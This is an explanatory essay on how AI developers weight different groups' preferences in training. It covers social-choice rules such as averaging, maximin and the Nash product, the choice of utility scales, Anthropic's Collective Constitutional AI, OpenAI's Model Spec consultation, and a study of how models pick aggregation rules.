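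Measuring how far each group falls short of its best result removes the dependence on constants added to a group's utilities, but not the dependence on their unit. In the two-group example, always giving the standard response leaves A short by 1 and B by 0, while always giving the new response leaves A short by 0 and B by 4. The best shared policy gives the new response 20% of the time, which leaves both groups short by 0.8. Adding 5 to B's utilities changes none of these figures, because B's best and actual results rise together. Dividing B's utilities by ten reduces its shortfall under the new response to 0.4, and the best policy then gives the new response 71% of the time.

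Using shortfalls also makes the result depend on which responses are available. Suppose the model could give a third response worth 5 to A and −100 to B. The model would never choose it because it is so bad for B, but having it available raises A's shortfall under the standard response from 1 to 5. The new response now leaves each group short by 4, so if the model has to pick one response, it switches from the standard one to the new one.

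Dividing each group's actual result by its best result, instead of subtracting one from the other, would cancel the group's unit of measurement, but the ratio would depend on where zero is set on that group's scale.

### What each rule needs to know

Welfare economists can analyse this problem with a framework that Amartya Sen introduced in 1970. It extends Arrow's framework to rules that produce a social ranking from people's utility functions instead of just their rankings. Economists can then specify how much information a rule may use by listing the changes to people's utilities that must leave the social ranking the same.

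D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used this method to compare averaging with leximin, a version of maximin that settles ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. They required both rules to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, respect unanimous preferences and treat people symmetrically. If gains and losses can be compared between people but levels of utility can't, the rule must rank options by total utility, which for a fixed population gives the same ranking as the average. If levels can be compared but gains can't, the rule must be leximin, provided that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result and that a further condition excludes the rule that puts the best-off person first.

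If the rule cannot compare utilities between people, dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies both independence and respect for unanimity, as in Arrow's theorem. This holds even if each person's utility is measured precisely on that person's own scale. Independence requires the ranking of two responses to depend only on each person's utilities for those two, and the size of the gap between those utilities is meaningless without another gap to compare it with. Voting rules avoid dictatorship by giving up independence.

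These theorems do not show that averaging is fairer than leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that utilitarianism ignores how utility is distributed, and that the ban on comparing levels already assumes this indifference. They also suggest that if a planner may compare people at all, it is most natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, derives a similar result for averaging with both kinds of comparison allowed, so the case for averaging need not depend on ruling out comparisons of levels.

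The Nash product needs a different kind of information. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes the version that Kaneko and Nakamura proposed in 1979, which multiplies people's gains over a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, such as the death of the whole society. For a chatbot, the baseline might be a garbled reply. If each group's exponent is its share of people, a response scores

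(A's gain over the baseline)^0.7 × (B's gain over the baseline)^0.3

Suppose both groups value the garbled reply at −5. The standard response then gives each group a gain of 5 and scores 5. The new response gives A a gain of 6 and B a gain of 1, and scores 3.5. Dividing all of B's utilities by ten multiplies both scores by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. But if the garbled reply were worth −40 to B, the standard response would score 9.3 and the new response would win with 10.3, because B's loss of 4 from the switch would be small relative to its gain of 40 from the standard response.

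Once the developer has chosen a baseline response, the Nash product depends on neither the constant nor the unit. The proposition does not apply because the Nash product also uses the rewards for the baseline. Park and colleagues mention a variant that subtracts each person's lowest reward, which does the same without a baseline chosen in advance. But annotators would reject a garbled reply almost every time, so their choices would be weak evidence of whether their reward for it is −5 or −40.

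*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) separates comparisons of levels, of gains and of zero points. The table uses the same distinctions.

| Rule | What must be comparable between groups | If B's utilities are divided by ten | If 5 is added to B's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Gains and losses | Result can change | No effect |
| Maximin | Levels | Result can change | Result can change |
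| Nash product | Only that each group has a meaningful zero | No effect | Result can change, unless the baseline rises too |
| Voting | Nothing | No effect | No effect |

Maximin requires more than a comparison of reward levels when a policy mixes responses. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, averages each cluster's reward over many prompts before finding the lowest average, so the sizes of the differences between rewards affect which cluster gets priority.

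### Ways to fix the scale

To compare gains and losses between groups, a developer has to treat some quantity as equal for every group. By default, that quantity is the noise in people's answers. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed something similar, counting the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice as the same amount for everyone. Treating noise as equal lets the developer use comparison data without adjusting them, but it gives more influence to people who make fine distinctions or answer carefully, whether or not they have more at stake.

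**Equal range.** The developer can rescale each group's utilities so that its worst response is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. With only two responses, averaging then becomes a majority vote, and the new response wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If the garbled reply is included, at −5 for both groups, A's range is 6 and B's is 5, so A's gain becomes 0.17 and B's loss 0.80. The weighted total is −0.12, and the standard response wins. If B valued the garbled reply at −40 instead, its loss would shrink to 0.10 and the new response would win. Equal range therefore reduces the influence of a group that has an extreme dislike, even of a response the model would never give.

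If the developer rescales utilities on each prompt separately, rather than over all prompts together, a group that is almost indifferent between the responses gets the same range as one with a great deal to lose.

A developer can instead use **equal variance**, dividing each group's utilities by the standard deviation of its utility gaps between responses across all prompts, so that one extreme response matters less. If the standard deviation is 1 for A and 4 for B, B's loss becomes 1 and the new response wins. If B's standard deviation is only 1.5, because B cares little about most prompts, its loss becomes 2.67 and the standard response wins. The method therefore favors groups whose concerns are concentrated on a few prompts. It also assumes that every group cares equally about the model's responses overall, so it gives too little weight to people who depend on the model more than others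 do.

Annotators can report how strongly they prefer a response, as in the percentage feedback that Park and colleagues studied. If people form these percentages according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a split of 73 to 27 means a reward gap of about 1, and a split of 98 to 2 means a gap of about 4. To connect the percentages with rewards, Park and colleagues assume that everyone's rewards share a common lower bound, which already compares rewards between people. Percentages let an annotator express a strong preference in a single answer, but two people may use "98%" for feelings of different strength, and those who exaggerate gain influence.

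Economists often compare the strength of people's preferences by asking how much of the same good each person would give up to get what they want. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) develops a general theory of the units used in such comparisons. A unit is a way of adding a given amount of some good to any situation. Each person must always prefer more of the good, and adding the same amount to two options must never change which one the person prefers. Once the unit is fixed, so are each person's utilities, apart from an added constant, and this is all that averaging requires.

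Suppose that, in the college-aid example, each high-income family would pay $20 for an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, while each low-income student could afford only $5 for an answer that includes it. In dollars, the weighted total for leaving it out is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = +12.5. Now suppose each family would wait one extra minute for the answer it prefers, and each student would wait 30. In minutes, the total is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 30 = −8.3, so changing the unit reverses the result. People who have plenty of a good will usually give up more of it, so measuring in that good favours them.

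Money may not be a valid unit here. A student who received a large enough sum would no longer need to hear about the grant, so adding the same amount to both options could change which answer the student prefers. Caradonna and Raines also show that no common unit exists if preferences conflict so much that, in some situation, no possible change would please everyone.

Where several common units exist, they can lead to different social rankings. When people choose between lotteries by expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, equal range and the Nash product are all sums of comparable utilities, measured in different units. The Nash product counts as a sum because ranking options by a product gives the same order as ranking them by a sum of logarithms. If preferences are varied enough, every valid sum is one of these three or a simple combination of them. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among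 the units requires further economic or moral considerations, and they do not claim that any unit measures what people actually feel.

| Scale | What it assumes | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the answers | Everyone is equally reliable | People who answer consistently |
| Equal range | The gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone | Groups with no extreme likes or dislikes |
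| Equal variance | All groups care equally overall | Groups with mild preferences, or strong ones on only a few prompts |
| Stated intensity | People use the scale in the same way and answer honestly | People who give extreme answers |
| Trade-offs against a common good | A unit of the good is worth the same to everyone | People who have plenty of the good |

### How exact the comparison has to be

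D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, accept that an observer has to choose comparable utilities before applying the theory. They add that fully rational observers may disagree about the choice, and that the theory can do little to resolve the disagreement.

However, a developer often needs much less than an exact scale. Sen used the term "partial comparability" for the middle ground, where an observer cannot say exactly how one person's unit converts into another's but can rule out some conversion rates. For each prompt, a developer can calculate by what factor B's scale would have to be overstated for the corrected average to favour the other response. In the two-group example, the factor is 1.71, and differences in how carefully people answer could easily be that large. If B stood to lose 40, the factor would be 17, and few plausible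 scales would change the result.

Facts about consequences can narrow the range further. In the college-aid case, one group has to read about a grant it doesn't need, while the other could miss thousands of dollars of aid and perhaps the chance to go to college. Most people would agree that the second loss is many times larger, even though neither group's comparisons could show this.

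## Who may set the weights

Better measurement can narrow the range of defensible weights, but people who accept the same measurements may still disagree about which to use. On a procedural view, no formula can settle that disagreement, and a weight is legitimate if the right people chose it fairly, even if another formula would have produced a different number.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued for this approach to AI in 2020. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes his view that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. A fair process gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept the principles it produces even if they dislike them. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who will never agree on a formula might still accept the decision of a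 panel that heard them both.

The main objection is that a fair process can produce a bad result. Suppose a perfectly representative panel votes 70 to 30 that the college-admissions chatbot should leave out the Pell Grant. Everyone had an equal vote, but low-income students still lose the information. Rawls distinguished a fair gamble, where any outcome is fair, from a criminal trial, which can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Setting weights is at least partly like a trial, because most people would reject a weight of zero for group B no matter who voted for it. A fair procedure is therefore a good reason to accept a weight only if the weight falls within certain limits.

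### Four claims to the decision

Developers have made most of these choices so far. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a summary of the project that Huang and colleagues describe, acknowledges that a small number of developers primarily set the values of AI models. The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they can see risks across the whole system and are accountable for the harm it does. But they have commercial interests. The company behind the college chatbot earns most of its money from high-income families, which gives it a reason to favour group A.

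Domain experts know more about consequences. A financial-aid adviser can estimate how many students would miss a grant if nobody mentioned it, which nobody can learn from comparisons. But knowing the size of a loss is not enough to decide how much of it other people's gains can justify. Bachmann and colleagues worry that technical arguments could override the public's views. They suggest a deliberative council that takes advice from experts and makes the decision itself.

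Users have a strong claim over answers that affect only them, since they know what they want and live with the result. Their claim is weaker when an answer affects someone else, as the landlord's eviction letter does.

The affected public includes that tenant. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. But many affected people know little about the system and have no obvious way to take part. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators could represent them, but someone would have to choose the representatives.

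These four claims conflict less if each applies to a different decision. Experts can estimate the +1 and the −4, and users can choose the tone of their own answers. The affected public's claim is strongest where one person's gain is another's loss, and the group weights also matter most there.

### How 38,252 votes became 75 principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Constitutional AI to test public control. In this method, a language model compares two responses using a principle from a written list, called the model's constitution, and its choices replace annotators' judgments of which response is less harmful.

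Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the votes into a constitution in five steps:

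1. **Moderation.** They removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also dropped requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity.
2. **Grouping.** Software sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.
3. **Scoring.** For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares.
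4. **Selection.** They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.
5. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

The result was a list of 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023). Sana and colleagues later used the same list to test their lottery-weighted models.

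*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but multiplying the shares gives a smaller group considerable protection. If 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 88% of all participants support it, yet it scores 0.71 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. But this protects only the groups that the software finds. If a minority making up 3% of the larger group unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement's score would fall by only 3%.

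The method also leaves out questions on which the groups conflict. If everyone in group A and nobody in group B agreed with a principle favouring the new response, it would score 1 × 0 = 0. The opposite principle would also score 0, so the constitution would contain neither. The model's answer about the Pell Grant would then depend on how it applied broader principles, such as being honest or easy to understand. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving trade-offs between principles to the model.

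The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models performed almost equally on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Paid raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. That gap corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

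The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. A model that follows the public's principles can therefore reflect the public's opinions less closely. The raters had not written the constitution, and no test directly measured how well either model followed its principles.

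### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all participants could read English. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec.

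Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average does not show how disagreement was distributed. It would be much more worrying if a fifth of the participants had disagreed with the Spec on every comparison than if everyone had disagreed with it on a fifth of them.

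A researcher and a reasoning model each proposed changes to the Spec based on these gaps, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The reviewers also considered risks that individual rankings could not show, such as large-scale political manipulation. According to a summary by the website LLMBase, OpenAI adopted a change on political content for a broad audience but did not adopt the proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

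The exercise was a consultation, since participants had no vote on the final wording and OpenAI did not check it with them. It also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI lists disagreement among participants as a limitation and says no single default will satisfy everyone.

The same study collected some information about strength of preference. OpenAI explains in a later post that participants rated possible features of a response from −10 to 10, where the distance from zero showed how much they cared. These ratings contain more information than rankings, but people may use the scale differently.

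OpenAI's staff still had the final say over its Model Spec in 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that any employee can propose changes and that people from several departments approve the final version. It reports that staff often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. But agreement among employees is weak evidence that the people affected would agree.

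### How written rules set group weights

A written rule can override annotators without changing anyone's weight in the dataset. Suppose the developer of a college chatbot adds a rule that the chatbot must mention any aid a student may qualify for, and uses this rule to label every comparison on the subject. Group A's share of the annotators then no longer affects these answers. The effect is the same as lowering A's weight below 0.8 for this subject only.

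The rule can decide the outcome even if it supplies only a few of the labels. In a pool of 70 annotators from A and 30 from B, the new response wins 51.7% of the labels. If the rule replaced just over 3% of these labels, picked at random, the standard response would win. In a pool of 85 and 15, the rule would need to replace about 20%.

An idea also gains weight when more principles repeat it. Constitutional AI picks a principle at random for each comparison, so an idea that appears in six principles comes up six times as often as one that appears once. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements partly to avoid this.

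OpenAI's Spec gives users more influence over some subjects than others. Neither users nor developers can override its hard rules, which mainly concern serious harm. Users can change defaults such as tone, sometimes without asking explicitly, but changing the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity requires an explicit instruction.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. This is an advantage, but a principle that mentions no group can still favour one. For example, a rule to keep answers brief would help the families who don't want to read about the grant. To find out whom a rule favours, a developer has to compare the model's answers with and without it, group by group.

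### What developers disclose about annotators

OpenAI's 2026 account describes in some detail how the company writes its rules, but readers cannot use it to calculate any group's weight. OpenAI says the Spec describes intended behaviour and leaves out details such as the training recipe. The company published data from its consultation, including summary statistics about the participants, but these describe the people who reviewed the rules, not the annotators whose labels trained its models.

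The public-constitution experiment had a similar gap. Huang and colleagues describe the participants in detail, but they trained both models on the same existing human feedback about helpfulness, so the public's votes did not change whose judgements that feedback contained. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gave more information about annotators, reporting the number of contractors, how OpenAI screened them and how often they agreed.

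To work out the weights, an outsider would need to know how many annotators came from each group, how many labels each person supplied, how the loss combined the labels, and which labels came from written rules. A developer could publish all of this as totals, without identifying anyone. The information matters because annotators make choices that the rules leave open. Sana and colleagues cite an argument that preference training gives annotators substantial discretion over which outputs count as better or safer.

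### When nobody tells the model which rule to use

Chatbots also have to combine people's preferences after training, when users ask them to make decisions for groups, such as which restaurant two friends should choose. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether models pick a rule for such decisions without being told to.

Each case listed two people's ratings of five options. In most cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating. In one example, the two people rated option C at 1 and 9, and both rated option D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D leaves the less satisfied person better off.

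Du used 1,000 cases with invented ratings and 1,000 with real film ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered every case under three instructions, for 18,000 responses. One instruction did not specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, one kept that decision for the users, and one gave it to the model.

In the 1,200 cases where the two rules disagreed, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time when the instruction left open who would decide. When users kept the decision, the models recommended a single option in one of 3,600 responses, and otherwise nearly always explained the alternatives and asked which to use. When users delegated the decision, the models always made a recommendation.

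Even with the instruction to leave the decision to users, the models usually recommended an option when both people had the same favourite. GPT recommended the shared favourite in every such case, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%.

The table shows how often each model's recommendation matched the highest total. Nearly all the others matched the highest minimum.

| Model | Invented ratings, instruction open | Invented ratings, delegated | Film ratings, instruction open | Film ratings, delegated |
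|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In a separate test, all three models applied both rules correctly in every trial when told which one to use, so the differences do not come from an inability to apply the rules. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the recommended option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

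Du selected cases where the two rules disagreed, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. The ratings also put both people on the same numerical scale, which rarely happens in real conversations. Still, a short instruction was enough to return the decision to the users in almost every case. Developers could make this the default for small groups. That default would not help with the weights used in training, because a developer can't consult everyone the model will affect at each prompt.

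### Electing a constitution

Bachmann and colleagues propose choosing a constitution with the methods that voting theorists study for electing committees. The candidates are principles, and the winners form the constitution. They observe that the process used by Huang and colleagues has no formal guarantees, whereas theorists have worked out which committee rules represent groups fairly.

Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles. Group A, the larger group, approves ten that favour its side, and group B approves ten others. If the most popular principles win, all ten come from A's list. A proportional rule takes seven from A's list and three from B's.

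Even this would not guarantee B any influence over the model's behaviour. If the seven principles and the three conflicted on a prompt, and training used a randomly chosen principle for each comparison, 70% of the labels would favour the response supported by the seven. Training would then move the model towards that response, as it would after a simple majority vote. Proportional constitutions therefore work better when groups care about different subjects than when they want opposite answers to the same question.

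The proposal also includes ways to test a finished system. One test uses the participation axiom, which requires that people never get a worse outcome by giving their preferences. A tester could compare the system's answers with and without a group's input and count the violations. Another test would check whether the same group keeps losing over a long series of decisions.

Bachmann and colleagues are less sure about anonymity, the requirement to treat all participants alike. People whom a system affects more may deserve more influence, and even a system that ignores everyone would satisfy the axiom. They want the weights for stakeholder groups to be chosen democratically at each stage of development. But their proposal is conceptual, and they leave open who the stakeholders are and how to assess their relative importance.

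### Choosing a rule for choosing the rule

A democratic decision about weights needs its own voting rule and list of voters. Someone has to choose those too, which leads to a regress.

The two-group example shows why letting the groups choose the rule may not resolve their disagreement. Majority voting leads to the new response, while averaging leads to the standard one. If the groups choose between these rules by majority vote, A's 70% choose majority voting. If they compare the rules by average utility, averaging wins by 0 to −0.5. Using either rule to make the choice leads to that same rule being adopted, so the outcome depends on which one they use first.

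Du notes that researchers have begun to formalise how to choose one rule from several, but any such method also has to start from premises about what makes a rule good. Some starting points are still better than others. Every country's constitution faces the same problem, and people can still tell an open process from one that a single company controls. Because every method depends on its starting point, developers need ways to correct a poor one.

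A developer can make the choice of weights reversible by setting them for a fixed period and then reviewing them. This requires keeping the individual labels with an identifier for each annotator. A later review doesn't help a student who has already missed an application deadline, however, and if the review uses majority voting, A's 70% can renew the rule that favours them. The minority therefore needs some power to reopen the question, such as a right to an independent review.

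OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. The same reasoning applies to group weights. A developer should publish both the intended weight of each group and the influence the group has after training, because pooling comparisons can turn an intended weight of 0.7 into an actual influence closer to 0.84.

A developer can also report how the preferred response changes under different weightings. The table does this for three prompts where the new response has a value of +1 for group A and harms group B by different amounts.

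| B's loss | A's weight is 0.5 | A's weight is 0.7 | A's weight is 0.85 | New response wins if A's weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Standard | Standard | New | 0.80 |
| 2 | Standard | New | New | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | New | New | New | 0.09 |

There is little need to debate weights for the third prompt, although a strict defender of maximin would still object. A public panel could focus on the other two. Such a report is only as reliable as its estimates of each group's gains and losses, so it should show how the results change if B's loss is larger or smaller than estimated. The last column is the most useful because readers can compare it with whatever weight they favour, including one the developer did not test.
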